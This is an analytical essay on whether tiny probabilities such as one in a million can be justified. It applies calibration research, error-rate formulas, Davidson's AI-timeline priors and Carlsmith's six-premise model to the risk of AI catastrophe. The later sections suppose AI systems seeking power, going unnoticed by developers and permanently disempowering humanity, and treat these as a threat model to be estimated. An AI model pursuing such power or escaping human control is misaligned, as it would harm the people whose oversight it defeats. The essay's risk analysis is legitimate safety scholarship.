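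The participants took their odds seriously, and most were willing to bet money on them. The researchers asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Thirty-nine said yes, and they would have lost more than $140 in total. In a further test, the researchers actually played the bets with the 13 of 19 people who agreed to take part. These people got 12% of such answers wrong, when odds of 50 to 1 allow for about 2%, and all of them would have lost money if the researchers had not waived the debts.

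Alexander's other laboratory example is weaker. People were asked how many numbers were in the Boston phone book and gave ranges that were supposed to have a 98% chance of containing the true figure, but 40% of the ranges missed it. In nearly 15,000 judgments of this kind that Plous cites, 32% missed. However, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern argue that questions about ranges make people look far more overconfident than other questions do, because people try to be informative as well as right. Saying that Britain has between one million and one billion inhabitants is correct but useless. The experiment on causes of death avoids this problem, since participants only had to choose between two answers.

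### Do the experiments apply to forecasts about AI?

Study can raise confidence faster than accuracy, so the results of a quiz on causes of death may still be relevant to someone who has studied AI for years. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case history in four parts and asked the same multiple-choice questions about the patient after each part. After the first part, they got 26% of the answers right and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence grew with each further part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

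Feedback seems to reduce overconfidence more than information does. Plous notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. People who forecast the next hundred years of AI get no feedback on those forecasts. Even superforecasters, who have had plenty of feedback on other subjects, were badly surprised by AI's results on mathematics tests.

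The weather forecasters' record also covers ordinary probabilities, such as a 10% or a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who made one prediction a day would need more than 2,700 years to make a million. Nobody has a record long enough to show that their unaided million-to-one judgments are well calibrated, so anyone who makes such a claim has to base it on something else.

Overconfidence can show up even on questions that nobody can yet answer. Alexander looked at a survey of about 1,400 readers of Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning. About 80 were at least 99.9% certain that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that they don't. Whichever group is right, at least about 80 of these 250 people are wrong, an error rate of roughly 32% or more among people who put their chance of being wrong at 0.1% or less.

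The same reasoning applies to AI when some people are nearly certain of doom and others are nearly certain of safety. Somebody must be badly overconfident, but we can't tell who from the disagreement alone. The 170 people who ruled out aliens may have had excellent grounds, and the 80 who disagreed give them only a modest reason to doubt their conclusion.

### Rutherford, Wright and Lalande

Alexander gave three historical examples to show that experts are especially unreliable when they declare a technology impossible. In the first, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "the merest moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

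Rutherford spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) shows that reports of "moonshine" reached New Zealand by the next evening. The phrase that Alexander quotes comes from a summary in the journal Nature. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, which he called "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about that method, which the blog compares to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. In a longer newspaper version, reproduced on the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, he adds that the knowledge might be of practical value "some day".

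Rutherford correctly dismissed a method that used accelerators. Szilard thought instead of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, which need no accelerator to push them into a nucleus. He did not yet know of an element that would sustain the reaction, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

Rutherford may not even have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. A decade before the speech, a newspaper article, *The Power of the Atom*, described him only as doubtful that people could tame the atom. None of this is evidence that he gave nuclear power a one-in-a-million chance.

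Wilbur Wright's remark is authentic, but it is a poor example of a denial because he was predicting a delay. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, he admitted in a good-humoured speech, when he accepted a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew two years after that prediction. If someone in 1901 had asked him whether people would fly within a century, he would presumably have said yes, correctly. His mistake is a warning more to people who are sure that AI is decades away than to people who think it will never come.

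The third example is the astronomer Joseph de Lalande. Less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew, he supposedly told the French Academy that a hot-air balloon was impossible and that only a fool would expect one. Fortier (2004), in *The Balloon Era*, attributes very similar words to the physicist Charles Augustin de Coulomb and dates them to 1780. Coulomb told the Academy that no human attempt to rise into the air could succeed and that "only fools would attempt it". The Montgolfiers first showed their balloon to the public, without passengers, on 4 June 1783. Two men made the first free flight on 21 November.

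If the words are Coulomb's, the gap was about three years instead of less than one. The example still supports Alexander better than the other two do, because Coulomb ruled out every method and two leading mathematicians, Gaspard Monge and the Marquis de Condorcet, backed him.

None of the three men gave a probability. A 1903 New York Times editorial came closer, suggesting that a machine that would really fly might take one million to ten million years to develop. *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, in the magazine Business Jet Traveler, includes it. If the yearly chance is constant, an average wait of a million years means a chance of one in a million each year. The Wright brothers flew later in 1903. The editorial writer was probably joking about the number, but people who say "one in a million" in conversation often haven't calculated it either.

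### The denials that nobody collects

Lists of bad predictions leave out the good ones. The 1815 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica dismissed attempts to fly by muscle power or springs as "incapable of answering any useful purpose". It was right. Cyclists have since pedalled very light aircraft over short distances, including across the English Channel in 1979, but nobody travels that way. No list of famous predictions includes that judgment, or the correct prediction that alchemists would not turn lead into gold in their furnaces.

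Because of this selection, the failures alone cannot show how often such denials fail. If experts made 1,000 denials and 990 held up, an article about the other ten might still lead readers to conclude that experts are always wrong. Alexander cites the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong", but a collection of failures cannot support such a rule.

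It can, however, count against a figure as low as one in a million. In the example above the error rate is 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. With three failures as clear as Coulomb's, there would have to be about three million correct denials of the same standing for the rate to be one in a million. Leading scientists are unlikely to have made that many considered statements about what engineers will never build. Even if we very generously assume 10,000 forgotten successes for every failure, the error rate is one in 10,000.

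This calculation treats all expert denials alike, but some deserve far more trust than others. The claim that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine rests on the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in many experiments. No such law supported Coulomb's denial, since smoke and clouds already rose into the air.

### Why one in a million is right for a lottery ticket

The main objection to Alexander's argument is that people make million-to-one claims all the time and are right. For example, anyone can say that a stranger with a ticket in a large national lottery will not win. Alexander raised this objection himself and accepted it. He said he could easily write 27 volumes of such claims by naming each ticket holder and stating that they will not win. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, exactly one of the million statements would be false.

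The experiments on overconfidence used questions with two possible answers, where a person needs knowledge to do better than a coin toss. In Alexander's comparison with darts, only a superb player can claim a one-in-a-million chance of missing the red part of a target that is half red, but a beginner can claim it when all but a millionth of the target is red. Stating a lottery player's poor odds likewise takes no good judgment, because they follow from how the draw works.

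The difference between a justified figure and an unjustified one is what Alexander called having a model, meaning an account of how the outcome comes about from which the probability follows. A person who wants to defend one in a million should therefore be able to answer three questions:

1. Is there a model that produces the figure?
2. Has anyone checked the model against what happened in many similar cases?
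3. Does the model fit the case in question?

For the lottery, the answers are yes, yes, and yes if the draw is honest. For a mathematical theorem, Alexander had to build the model himself. He supposed that about 5,000 great theorems have received as much scrutiny as Pythagoras' theorem and have stood for 200 years on average. That makes a million theorem-years without a refutation, so he put the chance that a given theorem will be refuted next year below one in a million. The reasoning is sound, but the limit is slightly too low, because such a record would not be surprising even if the true rate were two in a million. Both inputs are also guesses. Still, his record covered the right kind of case and was large enough to support a figure of roughly that size.

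A model can also produce a tiny number and be useless. In 2015, polls and past elections suggested that Hillary Clinton had around a 50% chance of winning the next presidential election. A model that gave each of the about 150 million eligible Americans an equal chance would have put hers at one in 150 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the model doesn't fit the case because voters don't choose a president at random from everyone eligible.

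NASA's estimate of the space shuttle's risk is an example of a model that nobody had checked well enough. The official figure was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, which Plous translates into one accident in about three centuries of daily launches. The shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th mission. The 24 earlier successes could not have confirmed the estimate, because even a failure rate of one in 100 would give a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 missions was one in 4,000 at NASA's rate and 22% at a rate of one in 100, so the accident was almost 900 times as likely under the higher rate.

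A probability estimate is also no more trustworthy than the model that produced it, as Alexander argued in an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*.

A claim that fails these three questions may still be true, and the failure does not show what the right probability is. Someone without a model may have good reasons to think an event unlikely, and can perhaps defend a probability of 1% or 0.1%, but they have nothing to justify a figure as low as one in a million.

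### The 2015 figure in December 2026

The critic's comment, as Alexander quoted it, contained no model. It would have been difficult to supply one. No law of physics rules out human-level intelligence in a physical object, since human brains have it. Nor was there a large set of similar research programmes that had all failed. The most-cited AI researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom had surveyed, gave human-level AI a chance of more than 70% within a century, which is 700,000 times the critic's figure. (Alexander put the difference at 300,000, apparently by using the researchers' 30% chance that it would not arrive.)

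The critic's probability of one in a million now looks indefensible. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still do some intellectual work better, so AI does not clearly meet the definition of human-level, and the critic's prediction covers another 74 years.

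How far the critic should have moved depends on how surprising these results are to someone who expected no human-level AI this century. Suppose the results were 100 times as likely if human-level AI will arrive before 2100 as if it will not. Someone who started at one in a million should then be at about one in 10,000. Moving from one in a million to an even chance takes evidence that is a million times as likely in the first case as in the second. So anyone who held the critic's view in 2015 and now expects human-level AI within the century must either claim that eleven years of progress provided evidence that strong or admit that the original figure was far too low. The second is easier to believe, given what the researchers were already saying.

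If human-level AI does arrive, the critic will have missed once, and people often say that one case proves nothing about calibration. For moderate probabilities that is nearly true. For a claim of one in a million, a single miss is powerful evidence. Suppose we start out 99% sure that the critic's million-to-one claims really do fail only once in a million times. We leave 1% for the possibility that they fail 10% of the time, like those in the laboratory. After one miss, the odds that the critic is well calibrated are:

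(0.99 × 0.000001) : (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 1 : 1,000

If the century ends without human-level AI, as the critic predicted, our confidence in the critic's calibration should rise only from 99% to 99.1%.

Alexander quoted the critic in August 2015, long before anyone could know the outcome, so this case avoids the selection bias in the stories about Rutherford and the balloons. The calculation would be misleading if he had searched through a huge number of claims for one that failed, because even among millions of well-founded million-to-one claims, a few will fail. Gwern points out in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that in a world of about eight billion people, even one-in-a-billion events happen several times a month. Alexander also mentioned several people on Facebook and Tumblr who wanted equally low options. Any of their figures that rested on AI never arriving would all fail together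 and count as one miss.

If someone fully expected human-level AI in 2015 and gave a one-in-a-million chance only to a catastrophe afterwards, a wrong prediction about its arrival would not count against them.

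## Finding the lowest figure an argument can support

Someone who expects human-level AI but gives a catastrophe only a one-in-a-million chance presumably has an argument for that figure. They might reason that developers will notice dangerous behaviour in weak systems and correct it before any system can do serious harm. Even a good argument may be wrong, and the chance that it is wrong limits how low an estimate based on it can go.

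Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this limit as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A scientific report on a risk provides only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is correct. To get P(X), the reader also has to judge how likely the reasoning is to be flawed, and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

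Take an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion. If it has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the total is:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the argument had put the risk at one in a trillion or at zero. With the same 1% risk, an estimate of one in a million is defensible only if the chance of a flaw is at most one in 10,000. Other inputs give these lower limits:

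| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1% chance of a flaw | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 0.01% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

A mistake could have made an estimate of one in a billion too high by at most one in a billion, but too low by almost any amount. The reverse is true when an estimate puts catastrophe close to certain. If an argument for a 99.9999% chance of catastrophe has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is, the argument supports only 96%.

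### How often careful work is wrong

Ord and colleagues began with the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. A 2007 study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about one in 16,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 0.12% for papers published in 2021 and that the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years over the preceding three decades.

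Only some retractions are due to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues relied on a study in which 62% of retractions were for honest mistakes. But *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* cites a 2012 study of 2,047 retracted papers, in which only 21% were retracted for error and 67% for misconduct. If the 21% also holds for papers from 2021, journals have retracted about one in 4,000 of those papers for honest mistakes.

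Many flawed papers are never retracted, and direct checks find far more errors. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospitals, where about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on them. They also cite a 2004 paper that found mistakes in 11% of the statistical results it sampled from Nature and the British Medical Journal. That paper contained a mistake of its own. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that its other main result, about the last digits of published numbers, came from an invalid test. (A third paper, *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, then criticised Jeng.)

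Larger checks have given similar results. According to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, 12.9% of 16,695 articles contained a gross inconsistency, which is a mismatch between reported figures that affects whether a result is statistically significant. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. Human experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 they examined.

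Many such mistakes leave a paper's conclusion intact, so fatal flaws must be rarer than these checks suggest. Still, an argument with only one chance in 10,000 of a fatal flaw would have to be much more reliable than an ordinary published paper.

Ord and colleagues recommend looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old left out radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered, so the theory was incomplete.

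An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations all are. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.5%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 98.4%. A computer-checked proof could raise the figure for the calculations to almost 100%, but the total would still be below 99%, because checking the mathematics does not show that the model describes the world.

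### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle accelerators, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that an accelerator in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, would create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. A 1999 analysis put the chance below one in 500 million per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. The analysis needed about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is:

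1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived by luck would be around to consider the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found no greater danger, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

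For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones failed:

1. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
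3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But if a mistake that undermines all three has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 10,000. Scott Alexander gives an extreme example of this multiplication in an essay on Slate Star Codex. Pythagoras' theorem has about 300 proofs, so even if each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are wrong would be 10⁻³⁰⁰. The multiplication is valid only if no single mistake could affect several proofs.

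Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure cannot be defended as an overall estimate. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster if it is, gives 10⁻²⁴, which is ten million billion times higher.

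Ord and colleagues then asked how low the risk must be to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

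Mangano was at the 2008 conference where Ord presented this reasoning, and objected that he could apply the same one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord estimated the risk from the LHC at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is one in 1,000, his range implies a risk of between 10% and 0.1% given a flaw, so nearly all of his uncertainty could be about the size of that conditional risk. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but everyone in the dispute thought that was by far the most likely outcome.

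### The bank model and the bell curve

Alexander's essay also tells of investment bankers who said their trading strategy had a one in 10¹³⁵ chance of failing in a given year, then saw it fail the next year in the 2007 financial crisis. He names no source, and the story seems to be a garbled version of a calculation in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008). By August 2007 one of Goldman Sachs's funds had lost 27% since the start of the year, and David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". (A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how widely results usually vary.) Dowd and colleagues, not the bank, calculated afterwards that on a bell curve one such day should occur every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years.

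The corrected story still shows how taking a model's figure at face value can mislead. Fat tails make extreme losses more common than on a bell curve. Allowing for them can make a practical difference, depending on how fat they are, though Dowd and colleagues thought it would not. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a 10-sigma event. The chance of such an event is one in 1.3 × 10²³ on a bell curve but one in 203 on one fat-tailed curve, where a 25-sigma day would happen about once every five years.

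Even someone who gave the fat-tailed curve only one chance in ten billion of being right should have put the chance of a 10-sigma loss at about one in two trillion. That is 65 billion times the bell curve's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the bell curve is wrong.

Banks' models were more useful for ordinary losses. The New York Times (2009) reported that Goldman got a useful warning from its risk models and other indicators in December 2006. But Bookstaber (2009) told the US Congress that value at risk, a measure banks commonly used, works "except when it really matters", because it assumes that tomorrow will resemble the data in the sample.

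### How likely is a disaster if the argument fails?

Finding a flaw in an argument for safety takes away one reason for thinking a disaster unlikely, so the estimate should return to roughly what it would have been without the argument. The flaw does not in itself make the disaster likely. Alexander gives two examples in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. If a model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, and the model is worthless, the estimate goes back towards 50%. But Bob's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players stays at one in a billion even if the draw is rigged, because nobody has a reason to think it is rigged in his favour.

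An argument with a 99% chance of being sound can therefore lower an estimate by at most a factor of about 100. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10% can lower it to 0.1%, and someone who started at one in a million can lower it to one in 100 million. Most of their disagreement comes from their different starting estimates, which the argument cannot reconcile.

A commenter on Alexander's post used the same point to defend the LHC. The theories that predict tiny black holes also predict that they evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the collider may produce no black holes, so a flaw in the physics could make disaster less likely. Another commenter parodied the approach by applying it to encryption software. By that reasoning, running the software would have to count as a threat to humanity, because the mathematicians who call it harmless might be mistaken.

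Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. If the argument that it is safe had a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1% in that case, each dropped pencil would have a one in 100,000 chance of ending the world. People drop so many pencils that humanity would not have survived more than a few months. Ord and colleagues replied that failing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out. That helps someone decide whether to drop it but doesn't show how small the probability is. A better reason to estimate a tiny probability is that people have dropped countless pencils without harm, and nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world.

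They also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a report's one in a billion as it stands. If the corrected figure would otherwise be one in a million, the combined estimate is:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even a reader who strongly doubts their reasoning should therefore raise the estimate about a hundredfold.

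For AI, a sceptic whose argument fails could fall back on the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction or on the 5% from ESPAI, which also covers permanent disempowerment. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the lowest estimate it can support is about one in 26,000 using the first figure and one in 2,000 using the second. An estimate of one in a million would require the chance of a flaw to be no more than one in 3,800 using the first figure and one in 50,000 using the second.

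A sceptic may distrust both surveys and start from a much lower figure, perhaps because it would be so hard to kill people everywhere on Earth. That is legitimate, but the lower figure needs its own defence, because superintelligence has no long record of harmlessness like the one pencils have.

### One route as a lower limit

A critic can name one way in which the event could happen and multiply the probabilities of its steps, instead of guessing how dangerous the world would be if an argument failed. The event is at least as likely as any single route to it. Alexander's route through greatly enhanced human intelligence has two steps, each with a 1% chance, which gives human-level AI a chance of at least one in 10,000. Anyone who wants to keep the total at one in a million has to say which step's probability is too high. Both would have to fall to 0.1%, or one of them to 0.01%.

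When an estimate is made by multiplying probabilities, those probabilities can be almost arbitrary. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes, but the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

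For a lower limit, each step should therefore get the lowest defensible probability, not the most likely one. If each 1% in Alexander's example could be ten times too high, the route supports a lower limit of only one in a million. Including several routes can raise the limit, but adding their probabilities is correct only if no two can happen together.

Alexander's route also ends with the arrival of human-level AI. If such AI has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the limit for catastrophe is one in a million, so this route alone does not refute a sceptic who gives exactly that figure. For people who already expect human-level AI, a more useful route starts after it arrives. An AI system might acquire goals that conflict with people's, its developers might not notice, and people might be unable to stop it from causing a catastrophe. If each step has a 5% chance, given the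 ones before it, the limit is one in 8,000. A sceptic who accepts 5% for each of the first two steps but still wants a total of one in a million for this route would have to give the third a 0.04% chance.

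## Building an estimate for something that has never happened

Sceptics and worried researchers both need a starting figure, but they can't get one by counting past AI catastrophes. They can roughly estimate the chance that human-level AI will arrive from the number of years people have spent trying to build it without success. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they have to split the event into steps and judge how likely each one is.

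### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning an unbroken run into a probability. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. If that person has seen three sunrises in three days, dividing sunrises by days gives a 100% chance of a sunrise tomorrow, which is far too confident. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. The chance of a fourth sunrise is then 4/5, and after N sunrises the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

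AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956 and has gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. If we count each of those years as a failure, then add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the chance of success is 1 in 72 next year and 58% over the next 100 years.

Davidson (2021) showed in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* why that figure is too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

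Davidson kept the one imaginary success but increased the number of imaginary failures, β (beta), because even in 1956 people knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/(β + 1). A prior is a probability assigned before seeing the evidence, and Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because they use only a little information about the world.

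After n years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (β + n)/(β + n + 1). When we multiply these chances for m years in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (β + n)/(β + n + m). The chance of success within those m years is the remainder:

P(success in the next m years) = m / (β + n + m)

For the next century, n is 70 and m is 100. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, β is 299, and the result is 100/469, or 21%.

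| Chance in the first year | β | Years of research needed for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 299 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | about 100 million | 1 in a million |

The estimate depends almost entirely on the first-year chance. Davidson estimated this chance from several reference classes, or sets of similar past cases. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures the list leaves out, he thought this class suggested about 1 in 300. Well-known mathematical conjectures have been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, which suggested a higher figure. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that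 they suggested at most 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, but considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, mistakenly gives 4% as Tom Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance of AGI. The 4% is his result for AGI arriving by 2036. Anyone who put it into the formula would get a 52% chance of AGI in the next century instead of 21%.

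### What one in a million would require

The formula gives one in a million only if the first-year chance is near 1 in 100 million. Someone who believed that in 1956 would have expected research to take about 100 million years to reach an even chance of success. The 70 years of failure since then add almost nothing to 100 million, so the tiny result comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

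Even if every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule still gives a 1.4% chance for the next century. A sceptic might start the record of failure that early because people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Davidson considered this starting date too, but argued that ancient years should count for much less than modern ones because technology advanced so slowly then.

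The sceptic could also say that human-level AI is probably impossible. Davidson's central estimate gave a 10% chance that it is. If human-level AI has a 21% chance of arriving when it is possible, then for the total to be one in a million, the chance that it is possible must be about 1 in 200,000. Justifying a figure that low requires an argument about minds or machines, because years without success are not enough, however many there are.

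### What the count of years leaves out

The formula treats 1957 and 2026 alike. Even a year in which AI systems prove famous conjectures counts as one more failure, because human-level AI still hasn't arrived. Davidson acknowledged this limitation, describing his estimate as one for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that the goal had not been reached.

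His calculations show how odd the results can seem to someone with more information. In 2021 he combined several versions of the method into a central estimate of 8% for human-level AI arriving by 2036. He calculated that this estimate would drop to 4.6% if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025. Some of that drop makes sense, since fewer years would remain. But AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2025, and someone who had watched that progress would have had good reason to raise the estimate.

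Davidson partly allowed for growing effort by measuring attempts in units other than years. In one version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and in another it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Because both were growing fast, many attempts would fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimates for that period were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. None of these versions takes account of what the systems can do.

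A commenter on the Less Wrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made a more basic objection: AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", so giving one a probability is useless. Davidson's method can do without the idea of trials. Choosing 1 in 300 for the first year is the same as saying that, in 1956, success within 299 years seemed as likely as not, and people can judge that claim without imagining a separate experiment each year. They will still disagree about it, and the 1 in 300 is no more reliable than their judgement.

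The formula is therefore most useful as a starting point. Across Davidson's preferred range, it gives a 9% to 37% chance of human-level AI in the next century, without considering what AI can already do. Progress so far should raise these figures, perhaps by a lot. ESPAI's respondents, who knew the state of AI in 2023, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047.

Applying Laplace's rule directly to an AI catastrophe gives an unreliable estimate. AI research has also gone 70 years without causing a catastrophe, so the rule would again give 58% for the next century. It would give the same 58% for AI ending poverty, because that hasn't happened in those 70 years either. The 70 years are also poor evidence of safety, because for most of that time no AI system could have caused a catastrophe.

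### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split one version of the catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he had in mind can outdo the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They can also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

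In 2023 superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, answered the same questions. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
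| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six (the product) | 5.1% | 0.2% |

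Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were twice as likely to be available, but about fifty times less likely to end in an existential catastrophe if they were. Arguing about how soon AI will become powerful would not help settle this disagreement.

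Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' differ partly over values rather than forecasts. As Carlsmith points out, whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of values. If the superforecasters had given that premise 95%, as he did, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest changes to the first five premises are enough to double it. Raising them by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%. Few people can tell 40% from 46% in a judgement like this, so the difference between a total of 5% and one of 10% doesn't mean much. Carlsmith called his original figure highly unstable and said his range ran from 0.1% to 40%.

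The estimate also covers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It excludes terrorists who use AI to make a weapon and anything that happens after 2070.

### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

When the superforecasters estimated the total directly, they said 1%, five times the product of their six answers. Critics of Carlsmith's method expect such gaps and attribute them to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a claim into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities makes almost anything look improbable. Twenty steps with an even chance each, for example, multiply to about one in a million.

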